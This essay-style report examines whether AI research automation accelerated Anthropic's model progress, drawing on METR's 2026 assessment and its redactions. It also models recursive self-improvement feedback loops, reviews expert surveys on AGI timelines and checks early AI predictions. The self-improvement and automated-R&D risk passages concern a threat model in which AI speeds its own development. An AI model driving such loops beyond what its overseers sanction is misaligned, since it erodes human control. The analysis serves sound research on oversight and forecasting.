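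A defender of premise 4 can fairly say that old contact between psychology and AI helped make the acceleration possible. That doesn't mean AI sped up because the sciences are converging now, and the reasoning models are not evidence that it did. This matters for forecasts, because if the acceleration came from an old idea becoming practical, more contact between the fields today gives no reason to expect another one.

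### AI systems that help build AI

Automation of AI research can't explain the acceleration in 2024, because hardly any of the research was automated then. The Decoder reports that AI wrote only a low single-digit percentage of Anthropic's code before the company launched its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. Anthropic found that the amount of code each engineer merged into its software was constant from 2021 to 2024, began to rise in 2025 and rose faster in 2026. Automation is therefore a serious candidate explanation for any acceleration from late 2025 onwards.

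The best evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and saw internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use its models for free for the work.

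For its main measurement, METR used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which covers both public and unreleased models. Since October 2025, scores on this index have grown at 1.9 times their earlier rate (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8).

That interval leaves out some of the uncertainty. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, points out that it covers only the error in each model's score, and not METR's choice of which models to include. The estimate also moves a good deal with the assumptions behind it:

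| Analysis | Rate since October 2025, compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis of Anthropic's models | 1.9 times |
| METR's alternative analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| METR's analysis with all developers' models included | 1.4 times |
| Anthropic's estimate for the Haiku 5.5 system card, without the newest models | 1.7 times |

Brinsa reports that most of the alternative analyses fit the data about equally well. METR gives two possible reasons for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated how good its models were, or other developers may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does. If the first reason is right, the old rate of progress was higher than it looked, and some of the apparent acceleration did not happen.

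Overall, METR judged that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though the evaluators wouldn't be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. Most, but not all, of the people who worked on the project held this view. METR explains that a marked acceleration would be surprising because research has diminishing returns and progress depends on growing compute, so some other input would have to increase a great deal to make up for both.

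### How much of Anthropic's acceleration came from AI

METR attributes most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, to the use of AI in research. This is a subjective estimate, and Bot Mutiny notes that METR calls it substantially uncertain. METR is much more confident that faster growth in training compute is not the explanation. It thinks that causes other than AI probably played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025, and that AI's share has grown since.

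The interviews help to explain how AI might have this effect. Brinsa reports that one researcher said people used to skip some experiments because each took a day or two to program, but tried far more ideas once AI could write the code. Models of recombination predict that if testing time was the main limit, quicker testing would help more than a larger supply of ideas from other sciences. However, another researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest cause of the faster progress, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much was due to AI.

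METR found that Anthropic's researchers mostly used AI as an assistant. The AI could not yet make the most important contributions to training a model by itself, although staff described some early signs that this might change.

Nobody outside the project can check how METR arrived at 80%. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the report, and METR said the company "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". The company wanted to avoid helping its competitors speed up. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check but defended the decision. He said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and promised a separate analysis from Anthropic in the following weeks.

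Bot Mutiny lists other reasons for caution. Anthropic cancelled a planned check of how it divided its compute between safety and capabilities before METR had reached a conclusion. One member of METR's team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access to companies later if it criticised redactions. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that Anthropic was preparing that same month to sell shares to the public, so it had a large financial interest in how fast people thought it was moving.

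None of this shows that METR was wrong, and its evaluators saw far more evidence than any of their critics have. But the 80% estimate is one team's judgement about one company, based mainly on evidence that remains secret.

### A rival explanation for late 2025

In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread, the blogger nostalgebraist offers an explanation that doesn't depend on AI assistants speeding up AI research. He argues that the 2024 acceleration was an acceleration at OpenAI, which then led the field for a while. Anthropic's models didn't speed up until late 2025, when their rate of improvement also roughly doubled. Each company has therefore sped up once, and nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic's acceleration may simply be the result of adopting large-scale reinforcement learning later.

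METR's finding about compute is only partial evidence against this explanation, because a company can move compute into reinforcement learning without increasing its total any faster, as in the example above. METR saw how much compute Anthropic used in each area of training, so it could have noticed such a move, but readers can't tell what it found. The explanation is also partly compatible with METR's own account, which gives causes other than AI a large role in late 2025.

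The two explanations lead to different expectations for other companies. If coding agents roughly double the pace of research, other developers with good agents should be speeding up again too. OpenAI's best public score on the Epoch index rose from 150 with GPT-5 to 169 with GPT-6 Astra about a year later, only slightly faster than the trend since 2024. This weakly favours nostalgebraist's explanation, because METR's case depends partly on models that Anthropic hasn't released, and nobody has published the same data for OpenAI.

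The two explanations also imply different future trends. A new training method should change the slope once and then leave a fairly steady rate, whereas research automation should raise the rate again as the AI assistants improve. The data on unreleased models are too recent to settle this. dprkay (2026) replotted METR's graph in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that it also fits a sudden jump when Anthropic built the first of its larger Mythos models, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate. Such a jump could come from making a bigger model, in which case AI assistance would explain less of the acceleration.

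In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, the writer Benjamin Todd had already doubted that AI assistance was enough to explain Mythos. He cites an internal survey in which only one of 18 researchers thought Mythos Preview could already replace an entry-level research scientist. Researchers would also have built Mythos with help from earlier, weaker models. This is a good argument about the jump to Mythos, but we can't infer much from it about October 2026, when Anthropic's staff had been using Mythos and its successors for months.

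### Why Anthropic's own figures were lower

Anthropic published lower estimates shortly before METR's report. Brinsa notes that in its public risk report in August, the company described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than a doubling. According to Zvi, Anthropic put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more in its system card for Claude Opus 5.5, released about six weeks before METR's report. The figure in the later card for Haiku 5.5 was 1.7 times.

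Part of the difference comes from newer data. Infobae reports that METR's figure is higher than the one in the Haiku card because METR included recent models that Anthropic had not released. These models scored well, which made the recent trend steeper.

The companies' and evaluators' figures also measure different things. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) describes Anthropic's threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress". Overall progress must be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and it must be plausible that AI is the reason. METR instead compared the current rate with that of March 2024 to October 2025, a period it thinks may have been unusually slow for Anthropic. Suppose the index rose 15 points a year in METR's comparison period, 18 points a year in the fastest earlier stretch, and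 29 points a year now. Progress would then be 1.9 times as fast by METR's comparison but only 1.6 times as fast by Anthropic's.

A doubling of the pace also differs from a doubling *due to AI*. If the pace is 1.9 times what it was and 80% of the 0.9 increase comes from AI, AI's part is 0.72, so AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old rate. The claim that AI has not yet doubled the speed of research is therefore consistent with METR's central estimates. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the study, reads the policy less strictly and thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold.

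Anthropic's public wording in August still sounded firmer than its private analysis. According to Brinsa, the central estimate in the private version of the same report was just below two, and the company said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR used one of the leading indicators in that version to calculate that progress had sped up 1.97 times. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had by 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

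### What researchers say about their own productivity

Anthropic's employees report far larger effects than METR measured. In informal polls on the company's Slack in October, they estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* adds that this was double what they had reported a few months earlier, when they were using Claude Mythos 5. The Decoder describes a more formal survey in March, in which 130 employees gave a median estimate of a fourfold gain from Mythos Preview. Anthropic thought the real gain was somewhat lower.

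Self-reports of this kind have been badly wrong before. In a trial in early 2025, METR randomly decided whether experienced open-source developers could use AI for each of their tasks. The developers thought afterwards that AI had made them about 20% faster, but they had taken 19% longer with it. In a later trial, METR (2026) estimated that AI reduced the time by 18% for developers from the first study and by 4% for new ones, though both confidence intervals included zero effect. METR thinks that AI was probably speeding up developers by late 2025, and that these results may understate the speedup because the experiment was missing some of the developers and tasks that AI helped most.

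The trials show that people can be wrong about whether AI speeds them up at all, so a poll answered with emoji is weak evidence. We can't tell from the trials how much a much better model helps an Anthropic researcher in late 2026. In a spring survey by METR (2026), technical workers estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable a year later. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, possibly because they remembered the trial.

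Surveys can also understate progress. In May, METR (2026) criticised how Anthropic had used a staff survey in its February risk report. Anthropic had counted a missing answer to one question as a "no". METR recommended a larger sample, different framing and more detailed answer options, and it pointed out that the company's argument overlooked how much AI could speed up research before fully automating it. These faults made automation look less advanced than it might have been. METR's criticism therefore shows that the surveys are weak evidence, but not that they exaggerate progress.

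Anthropic reports that its engineers merge eight times as much code as before. METR's Thomas Kwa used this figure to estimate researchers' productivity because a count of code doesn't rely on anyone's opinion. Kwa (2026) concludes that coding agents alone have more than doubled what each researcher gets done, if the new code is as good and concise as the old. Some of his colleagues disagree.

In a simple version of the reasoning, a researcher used to spend half her time on code and half on everything else. Economists often assume that a worker can partly make up for less of one input with more of another. In a standard model based on this assumption, her output is proportional to the square root of her code multiplied by the square root of her other work. If she produces eight times as much code and the same amount of other work, her output grows by a factor of √8, or about 2.8.

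This result depends heavily on the assumptions. If coding was only a quarter of her work, the same model gives a 1.7-fold increase in her output. If agents write twice as many lines as a person would for the same program, the real increase in code is fourfold, and her output only doubles. Anthropic itself calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the true productivity gain.

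Even a correct figure for each researcher's productivity gain would be too high for the company as a whole, because experiments also need compute. In the same kind of model, if progress depends equally on researchers and compute, and the supply of compute follows its earlier trend, researchers who get 2.8 times as much done speed up progress by √2.8, or about 1.7 times. The 12-fold gain in the Slack polls would speed it up by about 3.5 times. Large individual gains are therefore compatible with METR's doubling, though the polls hardly help us decide between a speedup of 1.3 times and one of 3 times.

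Comparing the same researchers with and without AI would be better. The Decoder reports that METR has called such an experiment hard to organise but extremely informative. AI companies would have to ask some of their best-paid staff to work without their main tool for weeks, and enthusiastic users would be the least likely to agree.

### Whether the acceleration can feed itself

If AI is speeding up AI research, each improvement helps produce the next. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) models when such a loop would keep accelerating without outside help. This depends on the product of the elasticities around the loop, where an elasticity is the percentage change in one thing caused by a 1% change in another.

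For example, suppose that 10% better AI raises research output by 5%, and that 10% more research output makes AI 8% better. The elasticities are 0.5 and 0.8, and their product is 0.4. A 10% improvement from outside the loop then leads to a further 4%, then 1.6%, and so on, for a total of about 17%. The loop amplifies the original improvement, but its effect dies away. If the product were 1.1, each round would be larger than the one before.

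A rough calculation by Cunningham and colleagues suggests that the loops are currently too weak to sustain an acceleration by themselves, although they seem to be getting stronger. This is compatible with METR's finding, since a loop that dies away can still raise the pace considerably while people keep adding improvements from outside. Cunningham and colleagues also warn that AI might get better at optimising the benchmarks used in AI research without getting much better at other valuable work. METR's measurement has the same weakness because the index covers tasks that a computer can easily check.

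*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) derives a similar condition in a different way, by comparing the strength of the feedback with how quickly further progress gets harder. In its model, progress can be rapid while the feedback is too weak to sustain itself, and the feedback can become strong enough before anyone sees an acceleration. We therefore can't tell from the pace measured in late 2026 alone whether Anthropic's feedback is strong enough to sustain itself. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop progress over the next year, but its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the study and it has little confidence in the conclusion.

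The loop makes it harder to divide the credit for an acceleration. In the example above, the original improvement was worth 10% and the loop added about 7%. The loop deserves credit for that 7%, since the total gain would have been smaller without it, but the 7% also depended on the original improvement. If that improvement came from neuroscience, convergence would deserve some credit for gains that appear to come from AI assistants.

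### How to detect a contribution from convergence

So far, researchers can explain the 2024 acceleration with a new use for compute and an old method that had become practical. METR attributes most of Anthropic's later acceleration to AI assistance, and the rest to other causes, including hiring and perhaps changes in training. METR has published nothing that singles out recent ideas from other sciences as a cause. Those ideas may still have contributed, because neither METR nor Epoch set out to measure their effect.

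A laboratory could measure the contribution of recently borrowed ideas by extending the method of Gundlach and colleagues. It would list the changes it made to its training in a given year, trace where each came from, and remove them one at a time from both small and large models. The important comparison is between the years before and after the acceleration. Suppose all the changes together made training 3 times as efficient each year before the acceleration and 9 times as efficient each year after it. If the recently borrowed ideas contributed a factor of 1.2 in both periods, they explain none of the rise. If their contribution went from 1.2 to 2, it grew by a factor of 1.67, while the total grew by a factor of 3. On a logarithmic scale, the borrowed ideas would then account for about 46% of the acceleration, enough to make premise 4 plausible.

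Anthropic may already have much of the information needed for this. According to Zvi, the data it showed METR included the history of its algorithmic efficiency and a record of which staff were responsible for which advances. The details are redacted. The staff record would show whom to ask about the source of an idea, though it would not identify the source itself.

Comparing companies could also help show whether convergence matters. If it does, a laboratory that works closely with neuroscientists should sometimes find a useful method before its rivals, and the rivals should progress faster once they copy it. The test would be more convincing if the neuroscientists said in advance what their idea should improve. For example, they might predict that a learning rule based on the brain would let a model learn a task from a tenth of the usual examples. If the rule worked in both small and large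 models, and engineers who hadn't seen the brain research failed to find it in the meantime, it would be reasonable to credit the contact between the fields.

AI assistants may make it harder to separate the effects of scientific convergence from those of AI research automation. An assistant could suggest a method from neuroscience to an engineer who has never read a neuroscience journal. METR would count the gain as AI research automation, and the engineer's paper might cite only computer science. A laboratory studying convergence would have to keep the assistant's records as well as the engineer's.

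## What experts forecast and how sure they are

Premise 5 is that experts are confident that machine intelligence is near. If they are, most should give a high probability to an early date. Several groups have asked experts for such probabilities, although the answers depend a good deal on who is asked and how the question is worded.

### AI Impacts' four surveys

AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016 about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which it defines as machines that outdo people at every task. Because the questions have stayed almost identical, the surveys are the best record of how researchers' expectations have changed. The last two columns of the table show when the combined forecast reaches a 50% chance of HLMI and of full automation of labour, which applies the same standard to whole occupations.

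| Survey | Respondents | Response rate | HLMI | Full automation of labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 2042 | 2098 |

The Hungarian news site Portfolio reports that for the latest survey AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses, received 2,052 replies and analysed 1,580 of them after removing people it had invited by mistake. (Portfolio gives the 2022 survey's HLMI date as 2059, not 2060.) AI Impacts sums up the respondents' view in the subtitle of *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought".

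AI Impacts published these results in September 2026, 21 months after collecting them. The respondents had not seen DeepSeek's reasoning model, GPT-5 or anything released since, so 2042, the most recent forecast in the series, may not be what researchers think now.

HLMI was 45 years away in the 2016 forecast and 18 years away in the December 2024 forecast. Most of the change in the predicted date happened between the summer of 2022 and October 2023, when it moved 13 years earlier. OpenAI released ChatGPT during those months. AI Impacts also began inviting authors from six publication venues instead of two, so the two groups of respondents differ somewhat.

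People who had been sure of 2060 would not have moved their forecasts to 2042 within two and a half years. The size of the revision suggests that many researchers were surprised, though it is sensible to revise a forecast after surprising evidence.

### From three answers to one curve

The year 2042 is when the average of the researchers' fitted curves reaches 50%. It is neither the average nor the median of the dates they gave.

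Suppose a researcher answering the 2023 survey gives HLMI a 10% chance within 5 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 50. A gamma curve fits these answers closely, giving 10%, 50% and 88% at the same dates. It also gives a 24% chance within 10 years, which the researcher never stated.

Averaging the years themselves gives absurd results. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reanalysed the 2023 data and found that the median answer for a 50% chance of HLMI was 20 years, while the mean was 1,310 years. For a 90% chance, the mean was about 457,000 years because a few people entered enormous numbers.

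The fitted curves sometimes distort what people said, because a gamma curve has only two adjustable numbers and can't always pass through three points. One respondent gave an event a 90% chance within 150 years, and the fitted curve gave it 99.98%. Adamczewski tried a more flexible curve that matches every answer exactly, but it hardly changed the combined forecast.

It matters more whether the analyst combines the curves by their mean or their median. In Adamczewski's comparisons, the median probability is lower than the mean in the early years and higher in the later ones, so the same answers make experts look more certain when an analyst reports the median. He prefers the median for convenience but has very little confidence that it is an improvement.

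### Asking for a year or for a probability

AI Impacts asks a random half of its respondents for years and the other half for probabilities. If people's beliefs are consistent, the two halves should give about the same forecast, because both groups are large and randomly chosen.

Experts' forecasts depend on how the question is asked. In the 2023 survey, respondents asked when the chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would reach 50% gave a median answer of 20 years. Those asked how likely HLMI was within a given number of years gave a median of only 30% at 20 years and reached 50% at 40 years. The time to a 10% chance also differed, from 5 years in the first group to 10 in the second. The same survey can therefore support a headline date of 2043 or 2063, a 20-year gap that is larger than the much-discussed shift between the 2022 and 2023 surveys.

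The effect also appears in questions about ordinary jobs, so the strangeness of HLMI isn't the only reason for it. When AI Impacts asked for the probability that machines could replace retail salespeople by 2043, the median answer was 50%. When it asked other respondents for the year in which that probability would reach 50%, about 85% named 2043 or earlier.

Perhaps people asked to name a year start by imagining that the machine will arrive, while people asked for a probability find it easier to imagine that it won't. This guess doesn't tell us which answer to trust. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* reports that earlier forecasting research found similar effects but did not clearly show which form of question produces better predictions. AI Impacts therefore combines answers to both.

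The effect has appeared in every survey, so it can't easily explain why the combined date moved from 2061 to 2042. The evidence that forecasts have moved earlier is stronger than the evidence for any particular date.

### Every task and every job

The gap between the forecast dates for HLMI and full automation of labour is even larger. In the December 2024 survey, the dates were 2042 and 2098, 56 years apart, even though the two targets are defined in nearly the same way.

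In the 2016 survey, respondents who had been undergraduates in Asia expected machines to do every task within 30 years, but expected the job of AI researcher to be automated only in 109 years. For those who had been undergraduates in North America, the figures were 74 and about 124 years. The gap is especially odd because an AI researcher's work consists of tasks, so a machine that could do every task could already do that job.

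The respondents may have pictured a benchmark problem when they read "task", but responsibility, colleagues and years of accumulated judgement when they read "occupation". Both questions are about feasibility, though, so the answers can't both be right.

Adamczewski found that the HLMI date gets far more coverage than the date for full automation, so people who learn about the surveys from the news usually see the earlier of two conflicting answers. He recommends combining the two, and his version of the 2023 results gives a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. His 50% date is 26 years later than the published HLMI date, partly because he also used the median instead of the mean.

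He has only moderate confidence in combining the two questions, because averaging two inconsistent answers doesn't make either correct, and 2073 could easily be a worse forecast than 2047. But it would be wrong to quote 2047, or now 2042, as the researchers' considered view when the same survey contains a date more than half a century later for nearly the same event.

The forecasts also assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption", a condition that Zvi's *AI Impacts Survey* quotes from the 2023 paper. A respondent who thinks a war might stop chip production for ten years has to ignore that risk when she answers, so if her answer is 2042, her unconditional date for HLMI would be later.

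### Doubt within a forecast and disagreement between experts

Suppose three experts give AGI a 5%, a 20% and an 80% chance of arriving by 2030. The mean is 35% and the median is 20%. Neither figure shows that experts as a group are confident AGI is near, and only one of the three expects it by 2030. A newspaper could truthfully report that experts on average see about a one-in-three chance, although none of them gave that estimate.

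Some statisticians prefer to take the geometric mean of the odds, which gives more weight to extreme forecasts. The three experts' odds are 1 to 19, 1 to 4 and 4 to 1, which average to a probability of 27% by this method. If the most sceptical expert's forecast drops from 5% to 0.1%, the mean of the probabilities falls only to 33% and the median stays at 20%, but the average based on odds falls to 9%. Adamczewski could not use this method on the survey because so many of the fitted curves were practically at 0% or 100% in any given year, and a single 0% forces the average to zero.

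The uncertainty in the average forecast of 35% comes partly from the experts' own doubt and partly from their disagreement. Statisticians measure the uncertainty of a yes-or-no event as *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is its probability. This is 0.2275 for a forecast of 35%, close to the maximum of 0.25 at 50%. The three experts' own uncertainties average 0.1225, and the remaining 0.105, or 46% of the total, comes from the differences between their forecasts. If all three had said 35%, the total would have been the same, but all of it would have come from their own doubt.

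AI researchers are individually very uncertain about when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will arrive, and they disagree with one another by about as much. In 2023, some respondents were asked how many years it would take for HLMI to reach a given probability. Their median answers were 5 years for a 10% chance and 50 years for a 90% chance, so a typical respondent's forecast covered about 45 years. Their answers for a 50% chance ranged from 7 years at the 15th percentile to 50 years at the 85th, a spread of 43 years.

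In Adamczewski's analysis, researchers' probabilities for full automation of labour by 2080 and 2100 form two large clusters, one near zero and the other near 100%. Many of these researchers are very confident, but they disagree about whether it will happen by those dates.

In the 2016 survey, researchers' HLMI forecasts varied with the country where they had studied, with a median of 28 years for China and 76 for the United States. Seniority and citations did not predict the forecasts, though we might expect experience to matter if the disagreement came from some researchers knowing much more than others. The regional gap suggests that the forecasts also reflect what people around a researcher believe, but the survey can't show how.

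On this evidence, premise 5 is false as a description of published AI researchers in late 2024. Their combined forecast gave HLMI only an even chance by 2042, and individual researchers disagreed a great deal. The evidence better supports a weaker claim, that researchers as a group treated an early date as a serious possibility but did not expect it. According to Korzekwa, Grace and colleagues, the combined forecast in 2023 already gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2027.

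### A panel with a different question

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) surveys a panel of computer scientists, economists and technologists every month (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports answers about AGI that FRI collected in April and May 2026, more than a year after AI Impacts' latest survey. FRI counted AI as AGI only if it was better than a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation.

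The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming this happens, the experts' median date was 2050. The median for superforecasters, people chosen for unusually accurate past forecasts on scored questions, was 2047.

These dates are easy to misread because they apply only if AGI arrives this century. An expert who gave both median answers would see an 80% chance of that and, if it happens, a 50% chance that AGI arrives by 2050. Her overall probability of AGI by 2050 would therefore be 40%. It would reach 50% only after 2050, when the conditional probability rose to 62.5%.

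FRI's target excludes physical work, so it should be easier to reach than HLMI, yet its panel gave a later date than AI Impacts' respondents did in 2024. The groups include different experts, and FRI's question also requires the panel to recognise AGI, which could take longer than building it. We can't tell how much each of these explains the difference. But the newer survey shows no sign of a consensus on a very early date by the spring of 2026.

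Asking what a panel will later agree on can cause confusion. In an earlier survey, FRI asked what share of its panelists would say in 2030 that AI had followed a "rapid" path, and the average answer was 23%. FRI's report first presented this as the probability of rapid progress. According to a comment on *Introducing LEAP*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, FRI reworded the passage after criticism in which the blogger titotal played an important part.

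Under the two readings, the same answer of 23% can reflect very different beliefs. One expert may be certain that AI in 2030 will be a borderline case that 23% of the panel will call rapid. Another may think there is a 23% chance that progress will be so fast that the whole panel calls it rapid, and a 77% chance that nobody does. Only the second expert thinks the panel might realistically conclude that progress was rapid.

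### Earlier dates and doubts about scaling

Some older surveys produced dates that look similar to the current ones. In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016), the median respondent gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by around 2040 to 2050 and a 90% chance by 2075. But HLMI as defined in that survey was much easier to reach, because it only had to cover most professions.

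In a 2019 survey by Baobao Zhang and colleagues, AI researchers gave a combined 50% chance of HLMI by 2060. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) notes that Zhang and colleagues had reworded many of the questions, including the definition of HLMI, so their date isn't directly comparable with AI Impacts' 2061 and 2060. They asked about machines that could do every task *or almost every task*. Their result is evidence that researchers still expected a long wait in 2019, but we can't use it to tell whether expectations had moved by a year or two since 2016.

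Another survey, for the 2025 presidential panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), asked about methods instead of dates. Of its 475 respondents, most of them academics, 76% thought that scaling up current AI approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. People often cite this result as evidence that experts think AGI is far away.

A researcher can think that current approaches will fail and still expect somebody to find a better one soon. Respondents may also have differed on what counts as current. One who thought that text prediction alone would never be enough might regard reinforcement learning on long reasoning as a new approach, while another might see it as more scaling. The AAAI result is good evidence that experts disagree on how to build AGI, but much weaker evidence about when they expect it.

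A small poll from October 2026 shows that people can expect AGI soon and still think it needs a breakthrough. The news site Cybernews questioned 103 people who had published or contributed to work on AI, including papers that had not been peer reviewed. It defined AGI as a system that does a wide range of intellectual tasks, including tasks outside its original training, at least as well as a well-trained person. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 22.3% thought that AGI already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% in three to five years, while 52.4% thought that it requires a fundamental breakthrough.

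Of the 103 respondents, 68 expected AGI within five years or thought it had already arrived, and 54 thought it needed a breakthrough. At least 19 must therefore have given both answers.

We can't infer the profession's views from this poll. Even with a random sample of 103 people, the 22.3% would have a margin of error of about 8 percentage points, and an online poll by a news site is unlikely to be a random sample. The poll's definition of AGI is also far easier to meet than HLMI. The 22.3% might reflect how quickly opinion has moved since 2024, but it might equally reflect the definition or who chose to answer.

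### What laboratory leaders say

The heads of the leading AI companies come closest to fitting premise 5. Sarma and colleagues reported in early 2026 that some credible forecasters, including leaders at these companies, expect AGI within one to four years, or between about 2027 and 2030. Portfolio notes that the median expert on FRI's panel expects much less progress than these leaders do.

Experts' individual statements are less definite than lists of dates suggest. For instance, *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) gives 2027–2029 as the AGI prediction of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and cites only "Blog post (2024)". In his best-known post of that year, *The Intelligence Age*, Altman wrote that superintelligence, a level beyond AGI, was possible in "a few thousand days". Two thousand days from that post is March 2030, and three thousand is December 2032. He added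 that it might take longer, but said he was confident "we'll get there".

Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, wrote in October 2024 that "powerful AI", which he described as smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, could come as early as 2026. He also wrote that it could take much longer. Summarizing this as "Amodei predicts 2026" would report only the early end of his range.

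In a 2025 interview, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind put about a 50% chance on AGI by 2030. He defines AGI as a system with all the cognitive abilities that people have. His date is much earlier than the surveyed researchers', but he thought AGI was equally likely to arrive later or not at all, so even laboratory leaders who give early dates are not always very sure of them.

### Who answers and who has a stake

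The people who forecast the earliest dates are also the ones AI Impacts is most likely to miss. It finds its respondents among people who publish in leading conferences and journals, where the largest AI companies now publish less. Portfolio reports that AI Impacts thinks these companies' researchers are probably under-represented. Including more of them would presumably make the combined date earlier.

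Low response rates are a more general problem. Suppose the 10% who answered in December 2024 gave HLMI a 50% chance by 2042, while the other 90% would have given it 40%. The average for everyone AI Impacts contacted would be 41%, much closer to the view of the people who didn't answer.

AI Impacts has done more than most surveyors to address response bias. According to its *FAQ*, it writes to authors individually, describes the topic only vaguely and pays people to take part. It also compared those who answered in 2023 with those who didn't. Researchers who had been undergraduates in Asia were only 84% as likely as the average researcher to respond, and they expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) sooner, so correcting for this would make the forecast date earlier. Women responded at about 66% of the average rate, but they made up only around a tenth of the people contacted.

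These comparisons can't detect differences of opinion between people with the same background. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* argues that the 2023 survey may have been biased towards alarm. AI Impacts replies that respondents who had given little thought to smarter-than-human machines gave the same median risk of human extinction or a similar disaster, 5%, as everyone else. This is a good answer about risk, but the timelines would need a similar check to show that concerned researchers did not affect the forecast dates.

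Researchers in neighbouring fields may give similar forecasts. In 2017, Toby Walsh surveyed robotics researchers and AI experts, whose median dates for a 50% chance of HLMI were 2065 and 2061, close to the 2057 that Grace and colleagues had found among machine learning researchers.

Laboratory leaders have a financial stake in forecasting early dates, which help them attract investors and staff. In an interview about AI risk, Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind invited viewers to be suspicious of her because a laboratory pays her, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. Academics can have a stake too, since a professor whose research depends on an alternative to today's models has more reason to hope that scaling will fail.

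Laboratory staff see models and experiments that outsiders can't, which could justify an earlier forecast. An outsider who knows only the forecast date can't tell whether it comes from better information or from self-interest. An anonymous survey of staff at several laboratories, using AI Impacts' questions, would at least remove the incentive to impress investors. It would be more useful if it also asked them to forecast results that outsiders could check within a year.

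## How predictions made before 2016 turned out

Premise 6 is that experts' confidence is good evidence that machine intelligence is near. AI researchers have been making dated predictions since the 1950s, and many of those dates have passed, so we can compare the predictions with what happened. The comparison needs some care because people have misquoted several of the famous predictions, and the best-known study of the others contains a spreadsheet error.

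### What the founders expected

The field got its name from a 1955 funding request, *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*. John McCarthy and colleagues asked for money for ten men to spend two months studying how machines could use language, form concepts, solve problems and improve themselves. They thought a "significant advance" was possible on at least one of these. Later accounts often describe a much bolder prediction. For example, a University of Sydney article (2024) describes the scientists as convinced that they could solve machine intelligence in a single summer.

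The workshop probably fell short even of the real prediction. Moor (2006) reports in *The Dartmouth College Artificial Intelligence Conference* that the participants came at different times, worked on their own projects and did not agree on a general theory of learning. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon brought a program that proved theorems in logic, arguably a significant advance, but they had built it beforehand. McCarthy said fifty years later that the workshop had disappointed him mainly because AI was harder than expected.

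In a November 1957 talk, published as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958), Newell and Simon predicted that four things would happen within ten years. These predictions are easier to check.

| Prediction for 1967 | Outcome |
|---|---|
| A computer will be world chess champion | IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 |
| A computer will discover and prove an important new theorem | None by 1967; in 1996 a program proved an algebra conjecture that people had posed in the 1930s |
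| A computer will write music that critics accept as having considerable aesthetic value | Hard to score, because the prediction doesn't say which critics or how many |
| Most theories in psychology will take the form of computer programs, or of statements about programs | False, although programs became common in the study of memory and reasoning |

None of Newell and Simon's four predictions clearly came true on time, and the chess prediction took 40 years instead of 10. The two were as well informed as anyone. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) quotes their warning that successful programs of the kind they had in mind were "still very few". They were very confident on the basis of a handful of programs, most of which they or their friends had written.

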